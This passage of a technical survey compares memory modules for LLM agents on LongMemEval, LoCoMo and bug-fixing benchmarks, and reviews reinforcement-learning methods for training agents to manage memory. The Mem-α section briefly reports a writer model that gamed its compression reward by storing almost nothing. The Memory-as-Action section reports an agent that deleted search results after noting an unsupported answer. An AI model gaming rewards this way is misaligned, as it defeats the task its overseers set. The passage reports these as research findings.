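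The difference An found is small enough to be due to chance. All three studies use LongMemEval, whose histories include dates that help a reader choose the latest value. None of them tested Zep, which scored best in Zhou and colleagues' test, with about 20 correct answers out of 45, compared with nine for full context. That result is encouraging but needs a larger test.

### When a store has the advantage

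An agent whose history exceeds its context window must select from that history or shorten it. BEAM's longest conversations have ten million tokens, about 11 times the largest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026) reports the company's own BEAM scores as 64.1% at one million tokens and 48.6% at ten million. Histories this long are a good reason to use retrieval but not necessarily extraction, since software can also search raw messages at that length.

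Models may also use a long prompt poorly even when it fits in the context window. Research from 2024 found that they often missed information in the middle of the input. Results from later tests on LongMemEval vary widely depending on which model reads the prompt.

| Reader with full context | LongMemEval (% correct) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (300 questions) | 14.0 | Wang |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.2 | Zhou, Wang and colleagues |
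| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.2 | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8 | Wang |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | An, citing the benchmark's developers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (100 questions) | 70.0 | Wang |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |

Claude Sonnet scored low mostly because it wrongly said, in 188 of 300 answers, that the information was not in the conversation. When Wang cut the history to about 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose to 38%, and with retrieved passages it reached 61%. Prompt length clearly hurt this model, but GPT-5-mini did well on histories from the same benchmark, so a 100,000-token prompt does not inevitably lower accuracy.

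These models are older, so the table is weak evidence about models of late 2026. However, Zhou and colleagues included GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, as one of four readers in a LoCoMo test. The ranking of the memory systems changed little between readers. On some date questions, every reader answered wrongly with embedding search and correctly with MemOS. A stronger reader could not make up for evidence that the search had missed. The test does not show how well GPT-5.4 would use a much longer prompt.

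Extraction helps most when the model reading the retrieved text is weak or has room for very little of it. In tests by Zhou, Wang and colleagues on LongMemEval, with the small Qwen3-1.7B as the reader, the best memory system beat searching the raw messages at every limit from 200 to 2,000 tokens. With larger readers, it led only at 200 tokens, which is enough for a few short facts but not for a few whole messages.

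Stores can also help a reader model decline to answer when the answer is missing. On BEAM's 40 questions of this kind, HyperMem scored 76.2% and the best raw search 61.2%. The comparison slightly favours memory, because HyperMem was the best of six memory systems and the raw search was the best of three raw methods. On LoCoMo's 446 unanswerable questions, the reader correctly refused 15.0% of the time with An's extracted records and 6.5% with raw chunks. An attributes this to the smaller amount of text in the extracted store, which gives the reader less to mistake for an answer. Both rates are far too low for an application where invented answers are dangerous.

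### Why published scores conflict

Published scores for Mem0 range from about half the questions right to nearly all of them.

| Benchmark | Reported by | Reader | Mem0's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5-mini | 57.7 |
| LoCoMo | Li and colleagues, the developers of MemOS | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 |
| LoCoMo | Mem0, the vendor | not given | 92.5 |
| LongMemEval | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5-mini | 49.0 |
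| LongMemEval | Zhou, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 57.0 |
| LongMemEval, 88 questions of two types | Wang | GPT-4o-mini | 72.7 |
| LongMemEval | Mem0, the vendor | not given | 94.4 |

Some of these scores predate Mem0's redesign of April 2026. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested version 0.1.118, and Wang tested version 2.0. The maximum number of records retrieved per question also varied, from ten in Wang's study to 20 in the March study and 200 in the test by Zhou, Wang and colleagues. A vendor can choose a favourable combination of these settings without being dishonest.

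The choice of questions can affect scores as much as the choice of system. An's raw chunks scored 43.9% on three LoCoMo categories. Adding the easier single-hop category, which many published scores include, raised that score to 65.1% and the full-context score from 59.9% to 74.4%. Comparing An's main result for raw chunks with a vendor's four-category score would therefore show a gap of more than 20 points even if the two memory systems performed equally well.

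Wang changed only the embedding model in a search over raw passages. Replacing MiniLM, a small free model, with one from OpenAI raised accuracy from 47.2% to 53.4% across all 500 questions. For a question about the length of the user's commute, MiniLM retrieved a passage from another context that mentioned an hour each way, while the OpenAI model retrieved the right one, which gave 45 minutes.

Switching raw search from MiniLM to the OpenAI embeddings erased Mem0's lead. On the 88 questions where Wang could compare them, Mem0 got 64 right and raw search with MiniLM got 54, a gap of 11 percentage points. With the OpenAI embeddings, raw search got 65. The sample is too small to prove that Mem0 and raw search are equally good, and it leaves out questions about dates and changed facts. Wang also excluded 12 runs in which Mem0 failed with errors, which may have inflated its score.

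In Wang's comparison of full context and raw search with MiniLM, the better method also depended on the reader model. Full context scored 14 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 31 points lower with Claude Sonnet. With GPT-4o-mini, the difference could have been due to chance.

Scores also vary with the judge. Wang's judge saw the reference and the answer but not the question. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that BEAM's published software also left out the question, and they put it back before marking. Mem0 attributes the differences between LoCoMo scores mainly to the judge, the reader and the use of reranking (a second sorting of the search results). Its leaderboard lists Zep's own claim of 94.7%, along with the 75.1% that ByteRover, a competitor, measured for Zep. ByteRover has published both 92.2% and 96.1% for its own product.

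Mem0 scored 92.5% on LoCoMo, almost the same as the 92.9% that GPT-5-mini reached without a memory module in the March study. The leaderboard lists no full-context score for the reader that Mem0 used, so how much the module contributed to the 92.5% is unknown.

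## Loose coupling between the memory module and the agent's policy

Most accuracy tests of memory modules consist of questions about past conversations, so it is obvious when to search. An agent in the middle of a task gets no such cue. It may need an old lesson at its fortieth step, and either the agent or the software around it has to detect the need, find the lesson and present it in a usable form. Critics argue that memory modules do this badly because they are only loosely coupled to the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action.

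### Control, training and format

In an LLM agent, the policy π is the language model itself. In a notation close to that of Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, one step of an agent with memory looks like this:

mₜ = read(oₜ, Mₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = write(Mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ denotes what the agent observes at step t (such as an error message), Mₜ the store, mₜ the retrieved records, and aₜ the action sampled from the policy. The read and write functions represent the module's read and write paths. The agent receives a reward at the end of the task, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.

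Coupling can be loose in three ways. First, software may run the read and write functions on a fixed schedule, so the policy does not control when they run. Second, the reward used in training may have no effect on how these functions work. "Loosely coupled" usually describes a module with both of these properties. Third, the records may be in a format that the model cannot use well, even if they contain the right information.

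| System | Control over reading and writing | Training on task success | Format of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | Software writes every message and searches for every question | None | Original messages with generated annotations |
| Mem0 | Software does the same | None | Short facts |
| MemOS | Mostly its scheduler and plugins | None described, although its extraction models are trained for extraction | Text, or KV caches that fit only one model |
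| Letta | The agent's model, through tools | None in the module | Mostly text that the model wrote for itself |

A-Mem and Mem0 use an LLM to choose links or edits, but in separate calls that receive messages and old records without the agent's current plan. A developer could give the agent more control by offering Mem0's search as a tool. Letta already gives its agent control, but it grew out of the MemGPT design, which has no way to adjust the model when a memory decision turns out badly.

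### A lesson that the search misses

Suppose a coding agent adds a discount field to a shop's order records, and a test then fails with the message "TimeoutError: test_checkout exceeded 30 seconds". The real cause is that the database needs a migration script whenever the structure of its records changes. The agent learned this in an earlier run, and the lesson is in the memory store.

| Stored record | Words shared with the error | Cosine similarity (invented) |
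|---|---|---|
| "TimeoutError in test_search: slow network, raised the limit" | TimeoutError | 0.82 |
| "test_checkout needs a payment key" | test_checkout | 0.74 |
| "Run the migration script after changing a record's structure" | none | 0.31 |

With k = 2, the search misses the lesson, and the agent may waste several steps raising the time limit.

An agent with control over the search could try again with "changed order structure", which would probably find the lesson. But it would first have to suspect that its own change caused the timeout. Developers could train the read function to retrieve the migration record when a timeout follows a structural change, whereas a fixed similarity score would rank the three records the same way even after a hundred failures. If the module had stored the earlier run as a transcript of 100,000 tokens, the lesson would be only one line in it, and the agent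 might overlook it.

Misses like this are common. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal et al., 2026) uses a benchmark of 99 bug-fixing tasks and 300 solved runs, with each task labeled with the past run related to it. It reports that Mem0 ranked that run first for 25.3% of the tasks, and LangMem, the best of four memory systems, for 55.6%. Plain embedding search reached 62.6% when the store held a short, structured document about each run. Many of the misses therefore seem to come from how the modules write their records, which a developer can improve without giving the policy any control.

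### The critics and their rival methods

Three papers criticise this loose coupling directly, and each proposes its own method as the remedy. *MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that an external module keeps the model from managing its memory in line with the task, and that the records most similar to a query are not necessarily the most useful. *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) argues that separating memory from the policy prevents developers from training the two together. It lists MemGPT, A-Mem and Mem0 as external controllers, but this describes MemGPT poorly because its agent makes many of the memory decisions itself. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed settings. A typical module fetches the same number of records whether the store is empty or holds thousands of runs, and whether the agent is making progress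 or repeating itself.

MemPO and MemAct, the method in *Memory as Action*, use reinforcement learning to train the agent's model to manage its own context. Both papers compare the trained agent with A-Mem on tasks that combine several search questions.

| Condition | *Memory as Action* (% correct) | *MemPO* (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no memory | 44.4 | 11.7 |
| Untrained model with A-Mem | 39.9 | 13.8 |
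| Trained model, no memory actions | 51.4 | 30.5 |
| Model trained to manage its memory | 59.1 | 37.6 |

A-Mem trails the rival methods by 19 and 24 points, but most of each gap comes from training the model on this kind of task. Models with that training and no memory actions already beat A-Mem by 12 and 17 points. Memory actions added another seven or eight points, and only this gain supports the critics. Little of it came from the timing of those actions. Zhang and colleagues' trained model still scored 58.2% when its context was edited every five turns instead of whenever the model triggered an edit.

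Giving a model control without training it may not be enough either. In preliminary tests, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 a tool for editing their own context. The models ignored the tool, called it repeatedly or lost track of the task afterwards. The paper gives no failure rates, and newer models may do better, but designs like Letta's that depend on the model's untrained judgement could run into similar problems.

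### A learned controller around an existing store

MemCon, the method of Jiang and colleagues, leaves both the language model and the store as they are and trains a small controller between them. Before each memory operation, the controller looks up the agent's situation in a table. The situation includes the type of task, how many steps the agent has taken, whether it has just repeated an action, and how full the store is. There are nine options, including retrieving a few records or many, inserting a plan from an earlier success, searching again with a different query, consolidating, deleting and doing nothing. The controller picks the option a with the highest score in situation s:

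Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the estimated value of the option, N(s) is the number of decisions so far in this situation, and N(s, a) is the number of times the controller chose this option there. The square-root term favours options with few trials, and c sets the strength of this effect.

When the task ends, the controller updates every choice it made:

Q ← Q + α(γᵈr − Q)

The reward r is 1 for success or −0.5 for failure, plus up to 0.3 for finishing early. The exponent d is the number of later memory decisions in the same task, so with γ at 0.9, earlier choices get less credit. Suppose retrieval was the last choice in the task, its Q starts at 0.5, and α is 0.15. If the agent succeeds after 10 of 30 permitted steps, r is 1.2 and Q rises to 0.605. If it fails after all 30, Q falls to 0.35. Calculating the reward and updating Q require no extra LLM call.

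In the timeout example, the controller would detect the repeated action and would probably search again. In the experiments, it chose a new search in 51.3% of decisions when the agent was stuck and 4.3% otherwise. But the new query is just the old one plus a standard request for an alternative approach. That request doesn't mention migrations, so the search could easily miss the lesson again.

Jiang and colleagues tested MemCon mainly on G-Memory, a graph-based store of past runs and the rules drawn from them. With GPT-4.1-mini, MemCon raised average success over six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points compared with G-Memory's fixed settings, depending on the agent framework, and used 10.9 to 24.1% fewer input tokens. Both conditions used the same store, so this tests access rules more directly than the comparisons with A-Mem do. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation,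 success rose from 59.7% to 67.9%, and the learned controller alone accounted for 5.2 of the 8.2 points. When an LLM made the memory decisions instead, in the style of MemGPT, success was 63.4% and the agent used 29% more input tokens than with fixed settings.

A longer test of 400 tasks gives some support to the claim that memory stores need active upkeep. Between the first and last hundred tasks, the success rate with fixed settings rose only from 44% to 45%. With MemCon it rose from 46% to 64%, or from 47% to 56% when the controller could not consolidate or delete records.

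However, the paper's numbers have problems. Most of the scores come from single runs. The paper also has a table of averages over five runs, but all 12 averages match the single-run scores to the decimal, which is extremely unlikely if they are separate measurements. One run on 100 science tasks can only produce a whole-number percentage, yet the paper reports 90.2% for MemCon with DeepSeek-V3.2. The results need independent replication before anyone relies on gains of a few points. They also provide no direct evidence about A-Mem, MemOS, Mem0 or Letta, because none of these was among the five stores that MemCon wrapped.

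Even if the gains hold up, they support training memory operations on success, but not giving the policy control over those operations, because MemCon gives the language model no more control over its memory than it had before.

### Supplying the right experience

REM gives a different reason to doubt that better search is enough. Chen and colleagues used the labels in the bug-fixing benchmark to give an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 the right past run, which removed the retrieval problem. The last column of the table shows the share of file and function names in the supplied text that the agent later mentioned.

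| What the agent received | Tasks solved out of 99 (each run) | Names it used |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23, 26, 25 | – |
| Summary of an unrelated run | 23 | 3.4% |
| Summary of the right run | 23 | 45.7% |
| Full transcript of the right run | 24 | 27.2% |
| Structured document on the right run | 26 | 64.7% |
| Structured document found by search | 27, 28, 25 | 69.1% |
| REM | 27, 29, 26 | 50.3% |

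A summary of the right run helped the agent no more than a summary of an unrelated one. With the full transcript, the agent solved about as many tasks as it did with no memory, and the cost per task rose by 70%. In the timeout example, retrieving the migration lesson might therefore not help if it came as a summary or a full transcript.

REM's structured document averages 270 tokens and describes how an earlier agent located the fault, understood it, fixed it and checked the fix. The current agent reads this document at the start. REM also keeps a longer record of the actual edits. It shows this record once, after one of the current agent's tests fails, and then removes it.

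With these rules, the agent solved 27.6% of tasks, compared with 24.9% without memory, at 17% lower cost. The difference in success could easily be chance (p = 0.22). With the document alone, the agent solved 26.9%, so the timing rules added less than one percentage point. Its success rate was 25.3% when the long record was shown at its first edit, and 24.9% when the record was left in the prompt after a failed test. These results suggest that format matters more than timing here, although none of the differences is statistically significant.

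Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with other models, running each one once. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 99, using the first run for Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | No memory | Document found by search | Document on the right run | REM | Long record left in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 23 | 21 | 24 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 27 | 25 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 29 |
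| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 43 |

The two strongest models solved two to nine fewer tasks with each kind of memory than with none. Chen and colleagues suggest that another run's solution replaces the agent's own reasoning when it would have found the fault unaided. This is worrying for anyone adding memory to a current model, but each model had only one no-memory run. If that run scored high by chance, memory would look harmful in all four comparisons for that model.

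### A second model that watches the agent

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a separate memory agent to decide when the main agent needs a reminder. After every step, the memory agent reads the last eight messages, updates a store of facts and past attempts, and sends the main agent either a short reminder or nothing. In one customer-service task, a traveller claimed Gold status, but the airline's records showed a Regular member. Without the memory agent, the main agent paid compensation based on the claim. With it, the main agent received a reminder to rely on the verified record. The record was already in the conversation, so the main agent needed a prompt to use it more than a search to find it.

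With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 37.6%. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, its score rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 was also the main agent, the gains were only 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench (two tasks out of 85) and 2.5 points on τ²-Bench. Some of Sonnet's larger gain may come from a stronger model's advice.

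Tests of the separate parts suggest the same thing. In one set of τ²-Bench runs, the full system solved 61.2% of tasks. A version with no store, which gave advice based only on recent messages, and Mem0 with ordinary search each solved 60.8%, one task fewer out of 278. A version that had to send a reminder at every step solved 61.5%. The full system did better when the three service domains were weighted equally, mainly because it solved five more airline tasks than Mem0. This is weak evidence that choosing when to intervene works better than ordinary retrieval, and making that choice requires at least one extra call to an expensive model at every step.

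A cheaper memory agent seems to need training before it helps. Adding an untrained memory agent with 27 billion parameters to an unchanged Qwen3.5 agent lowered the average reward on a set of terminal tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training on examples and then on task success, the memory agent raised the reward to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, the trained version increased the share of solved tasks from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

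### Portability between models

The main argument for keeping memory separate is portability. A company that uses a closed model through an API often cannot train its weights, but it can add text to the prompt. Wu and colleagues' memory agent worked with Claude models this way. A company that switches models can also keep using a folder of text records, which people can still inspect and correct, whereas if it had trained the old model to manage its own memory, it would have to train the new one too.

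Text records, unlike MemOS's KV caches, can move to a new model, but they may be less useful to it. Yang and colleagues had seven models write notes on evidence for multi-step questions, then answer from their own notes and from the others'. Models scored 13.7 F1 points higher with their own notes than with the others' on one dataset, and 25.9 points higher on another. The gaps are large, though the test used only 34 questions per dataset and the notes covered a single question rather than months of work. An agent that keeps its records when it changes models may therefore still become less accurate.

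Rosetta Memory uses two small trained models to close this gap. The first turns each note into neutral facts, and the second presents those facts in a form that suits the model reading them. For example, the second might give one model a table of films, directors and birth years, and another a chain of evidence. Yang and colleagues trained both on successful runs. With this system, models no longer did better when reading their own notes, and average F1 rose from 29.7 to 57.3 on one dataset and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the other.

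Translation between models explains only part of that rise. The averages imply that models reading their own notes also improved, from about 41 to 57 points on the first dataset, so the small models must also have improved the notes in general. Rosetta Memory stayed ahead of two simpler methods on one dataset, and in most cases on another, even when Yang and colleagues replaced up to six models with ones absent from training.

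These results weaken the claim that memory has to be part of the policy to benefit from training. MemCon, Rosetta Memory and the trained memory agent all learn from task success while the main model stays unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also describe their method as complementary to external stores, because details that an agent deletes from its context are otherwise lost. The critics have a stronger case against modules that never learn from results, including A-Mem and Mem0 as released. None of these papers compares a policy trained to manage its memory with an equally well-trained separate module on the same tasks, so they do not show which arrangement works better.

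A portable memory store may also stop helping when the agent's model changes, since REM's documents seemed to help weaker models and hurt stronger ones. Chen and colleagues recommend a short trial without memory for each agent model, so a team that upgrades its model would need to repeat the trial even if the store hasn't changed.

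## Training agents to manage their own memory

A-Mem and Mem0 cannot learn from an agent's successes and failures. Reinforcement learning makes this possible by adjusting a model's weights according to how well its attempts turn out. Since August 2025, several groups have used it to train models that operate an external memory store, while others have trained agents to edit their own prompts as they work.

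### Learning from groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. Nobody has to label the correct memory operation for every message. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without this network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt i with the rest of its group:

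Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward and Aᵢ is the advantage. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

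Credit assignment means working out which choices deserve the reward or the blame. Memory makes it harder because a write may matter only hundreds of turns later. Suppose an agent makes 200 writes during a conversation and then gets one question wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives all 200 writes the same negative advantage, although perhaps only one of them concerned the question. Even that write may have been correct if the search failed to find the record. The systems below differ mainly in how they approach this problem.

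### Memory-R1: a trained manager and a trained answerer

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained one model to choose among Mem0's four operations (add, update, delete and do nothing). In one LoCoMo conversation, Andrew adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. Before training, the model treated the second adoption as a contradiction, deleted two records about Buddy and added one about Scout. After training, it updated the old record to include both dogs.

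Each training example for the manager contains one new turn, the questions linked to it, and a temporary store that GPT-4o-mini builds from earlier turns. The manager changes the store, a second model with fixed weights answers from it, and the manager receives a reward if the answer matches the reference exactly. Each question comes soon after the write it depends on, which avoids most of the difficulty of tracing a reward back to a particular write but gives the manager little practice in judging what will matter much later.

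Yan and colleagues then keep the manager fixed and train the answering model. The answering model receives 60 records, 30 for each speaker, and lists the relevant ones before it answers. They used 152 LoCoMo questions for training and 1,307 for testing. They split the data 1:1:8 between training, validation and testing, so all 152 training questions probably came from one of the ten conversations.

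| System | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | Llama-3.1-8B, judge (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 29.2 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 40.8 |
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| Same design, trained to imitate GPT-5 | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 41.1 | 57.5 | 41.7 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 45.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

Memory-R1 easily beat both untrained systems, but training a model to imitate GPT-5 produced most of the same gain without reinforcement learning. By the judge's scores, Memory-R1 gained 17 points over Mem0 with Llama, and imitation alone gained 13. With Qwen, imitation gained nearly all of the eight points. When trained with PPO, Memory-R1 scored below the imitation model.

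Better reading of the memory also seems to account for more of the gain than better writing to it. With Llama, training the answering model raised the judge's score from 47.8% to 62.7%. A-Mem and Mem0 had no trained reader, so the table does not show how their stores would have compared under equal conditions. The F1 gains also partly reflect answer style, because an exact-match reward trains a model to answer "Yes" instead of writing a full sentence. When Yan and colleagues used the judge's verdict as the PPO reward instead, the judge's score rose to 63.6% but F1 fell to 33.7.

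Memory-R1's comparison has no full-context baseline. The only baseline that used raw text searched over chunks of the conversation and scored 13.6% with Llama. In the MemOS developers' LoCoMo test, chunk search with GPT-4o-mini scored 56 to 58%. Llama is the weaker model, which may explain some of the gap, but the low score makes it doubtful that Memory-R1 was compared with a well-configured alternative.

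### Mem-α: training only the writer

In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write a more elaborate store, with a core summary of at most 512 tokens, a list of facts and a list of dated events. BM25 search and the answering model, Qwen3-32B, stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from what Qwen3-4B writes.

The writer processes a history chunk by chunk and may make several edits for each chunk. Its reward for chunk t is

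rₜ = correctness + format + 0.05 × compression + 0.1 × content

Correctness is the share of questions the answering model gets right at the end. Format is the share of the writer's tool calls that run without errors, compression is 1 minus the length of the store divided by the length of the history, and content is the share of edits that another model considers valid. If 80% of answers are right, every call works, the store is 30% as long as the history and 90% of the edits are valid, the reward is 0.8 + 1 + (0.05 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 1.925. Each chunk gets its own format and content scores, but all chunks share the same correctness score, so the reward still doesn't show which edit led to a wrong answer.

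The reward weights need careful tuning. With a weight of 0.2 on compression, the writer learned to earn reward by storing very little. On a task about learning labels from examples, the store shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800, and accuracy fell from 65.8% to 17.6%.

Wang and colleagues trained on histories of up to 30,000 tokens and tested on nine MemoryAgentBench tasks, whose histories averaged 207,000 tokens. The averages below are calculated from the individual task scores. The paper's reported averages for the two baselines, 46.1 and 50.2, are lower than the averages calculated from those scores.

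| Method | Average of nine tasks | LongMemEval (%) | Tokens stored or read |
|---|---|---|---|
| History cut to 32,000 tokens | 48.0 | 29.2 | 33,000 |
| BM25, best two chunks | 53.2 | 58.1 | 207,000 |
| Mem-α | 59.2 | 52.0 | 129,000 |

Mem-α led by six points on average but scored below BM25 on LongMemEval. The long-context condition included only part of each history, so it is not a full-context baseline. On the shorter validation histories, which fit in the context window, Mem-α averaged 61.9, compared with 58.8 for full context. More than half of that lead came from summarising books, where both methods scored poorly.

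Training clearly improved the writer, which had averaged 39 on the validation tasks beforehand. After training, its store was more than half as long as the history on most MemoryAgentBench tasks, and slightly longer than the history on two labelling tasks. When accuracy determined most of the reward, the model often kept most of the text, which agrees with the evidence that extraction loses too much. Wang and colleagues left out the benchmark's tasks on facts that change, so the results do not show whether Mem-α learned when to overwrite a fact.

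### Memory-as-Action: deleting text during a task

Zhang and colleagues give the agent's own model a tool that deletes chosen steps from its prompt and adds a note in their place. Each earlier tool call has an identifier. An agent that has finished the first of three research questions might delete six old searches by listing their identifiers, and write a note with the answer and the next thing to look up. The note stays in the prompt like any other step, and the agent can delete it later.

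Deletion causes a problem for training. Normally, an attempt is one growing sequence in which the model produced each token after reading everything before it. The training software can therefore process the sequence once and calculate how likely the model was to produce each token. Suppose instead that an attempt goes like this:

| Step | Action | Steps in the prompt when the model acts |
|---|---|---|
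| 1 | Search for the founder of a company | none |
| 2 | Search for the founder's birthplace | 1 |
| 3 | Delete step 1 and write a note with the founder's name | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Search for the birthplace's population | 2, 3 |

If the software processes all four steps as one sequence, it calculates the probability of step 4 as if step 1 were still in the prompt, so the update is based on a prompt the agent never had at step 4. Hiding step 1 from step 4 does not fix this, because the model read step 1 before processing step 2, so the keys and values saved for step 2 contain information from step 1.

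This can be fixed by splitting the attempt wherever the agent edits its prompt. In this example, the first segment begins with the task and is used to train the model on steps 1 to 3. The second begins with the edited prompt, which contains step 2 and the note, and is used to train the model only on step 4. Within each segment the prompt only grows, so standard training software can process it. Every segment is assigned the advantage computed for the whole attempt.

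The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −0.1 if the agent exceeds 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps. A harmful deletion therefore receives the same credit as a useful one if the attempt succeeds, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

The method was tested on tasks that combine several unrelated questions, which an agent answers by searching. The model in the table's first row has 235 billion parameters, and the others have 14 billion.

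| Condition | Correct, 2 questions (%) | Correct, 8 questions (%) | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, full context | 58.0 | 48.9 | 167,000 |
| Untrained, full context | 51.0 | 37.8 | 65,000 |
| Untrained, last 8,000 tokens only | 51.7 | 47.5 | 38,000 |
| Untrained, with A-Mem | 43.0 | 33.9 | 39,000 |
| Trained, no memory actions | 62.5 | 39.3 | 193,000 |
| Trained, with memory actions | 66.0 | 54.3 | 82,000 |

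The paper's headline figure, a 51% shorter context, comes from comparing the last row with the first. The average prompt was about 3,500 tokens, roughly half the larger model's, and total token use fell by 51%. The trained model without memory actions is a better comparison because it has the same size and training. Compared with that model, memory actions cut token use by 57% and raised the score by 15 points on eight questions.

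Part of this benefit requires no training. Keeping only the last 8,000 tokens raised the untrained model's score on eight questions by ten points and used fewer tokens than any other condition. Memory actions made little difference on short tasks. Across five benchmarks with one question per task, the trained models averaged 53.7% with them and 53.5% without.

A bad note is hard to correct once the agent has deleted the evidence. In one failed attempt, the agent searched for an American actress born in 1956 who had recorded a particular song. It found nobody, so it wrote a note naming Toni Braxton, deleted seven search results and gave that name as its answer.

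### MemPO: a reward for each summary

MemPO addresses the credit problem by scoring the agent's memory at every step. At each step, the agent writes a summary of its progress, reasons about what to do and calls a tool. The next prompt contains only the task and that step, including the summary, so the agent loses any details from earlier steps that the summary omits.

During training, Li and colleagues measure how likely the model is to produce the known correct answer after reading only the summary. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the measure is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. From this they subtract the same measure for the unsummarised earlier steps. If that is 0.5, the summary's reward is 0.1. They compare this reward within the group and add the resulting advantage to the summary's tokens. All other tokens receive only the advantage for the final result.

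With ordinary GRPO, summaries became less informative by this measure over the first ten steps of a task with ten questions, but with the extra reward they became more informative. The measure requires knowing the answer in advance, so it suits factual questions but not tasks with many acceptable results, such as designing a website.

The MemPO agent uses Qwen2.5-7B and answers several questions per task by searching Wikipedia. On tasks with two questions, it reached an F1 of 56.5, compared with 54.6 for a model with the same kind of training that kept its full context. On tasks with ten questions, the scores were 24.2 and 11.0, and A-Mem with an untrained model scored 5.6. MemPO used 73% fewer tokens than the trained full-context model and 55% fewer than A-Mem. Its F1 advantage over full context grew with the number of questions, but an F1 of 24 means that most answers on the ten-question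 tasks were still wrong.

### UMA: rewarding a write for later questions

A long-term store has to serve questions that nobody has asked yet, so it can't leave out as much as a summary written for one known task. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents UMA, a system built for this case. One model, based on Qwen3-4B, writes the store and later answers questions from it, using both the records it wrote and a search over the original text.

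For each training history, the model builds 16 different stores and answers the same set of questions from each one. Each writing session receives the average score of the answers from its store, plus a smaller reward for valid tool calls. If one store leads to correct answers on eight of ten questions and another on five, all the writing sessions behind the first receive 0.8 and those behind the second receive 0.5, before the tool-call reward. This favours records that are useful for many questions, but it still does not show which write led to the higher score.

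UMA was compared with other systems on 13 benchmarks, with at most 16,000 tokens for each writing or answering session. The table gives the average and three of the individual results.

| System | Average (%) | LoCoMo (%) | LongMemEval (%) | TREC-Fine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History cut to the token limit | 50.3 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Raw text search, top 20 chunks | 53.5 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 14.0 |
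| A-Mem | 58.8 | 45.9 | 31.8 | 16.0 |
| Mem-α | 63.0 | 40.9 | 53.8 | 62.0 |
| UMA trained only to search raw text | 62.6 | 44.2 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| UMA | 75.9 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 75.0 |

The last two rows come from the same base model, trained with and without the ability to write a store. The store added 13 points to the average but only two or three on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, where ordinary search over raw text beat both versions. It helped far more on TREC-Fine, where the model classifies sentences after seeing many labelled examples. This is good evidence for training a model to build a store when answers depend on patterns across a history, but weak evidence for doing so when they depend on a few past messages.

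The group also made a test called Ledger-QA, in which users mention purchases over many chats and later ask for totals. A version of UMA trained on this task scored 25.0% after 500 sessions, compared with 5.8% for raw search. In a separate test, the trained model correctly added five numbers only a quarter of the time. A real expense tracker would be much safer if it saved each purchase in a database and let ordinary software add them up.

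### Uni-Mem: separating bad writes from bad searches

*UNI-MEM* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more precise method of credit assignment. Its memory manager, also based on Qwen3-4B, operates Mem0's database without using Mem0's extraction prompts. It can search several times before it changes a record or returns evidence to a separate answering model.

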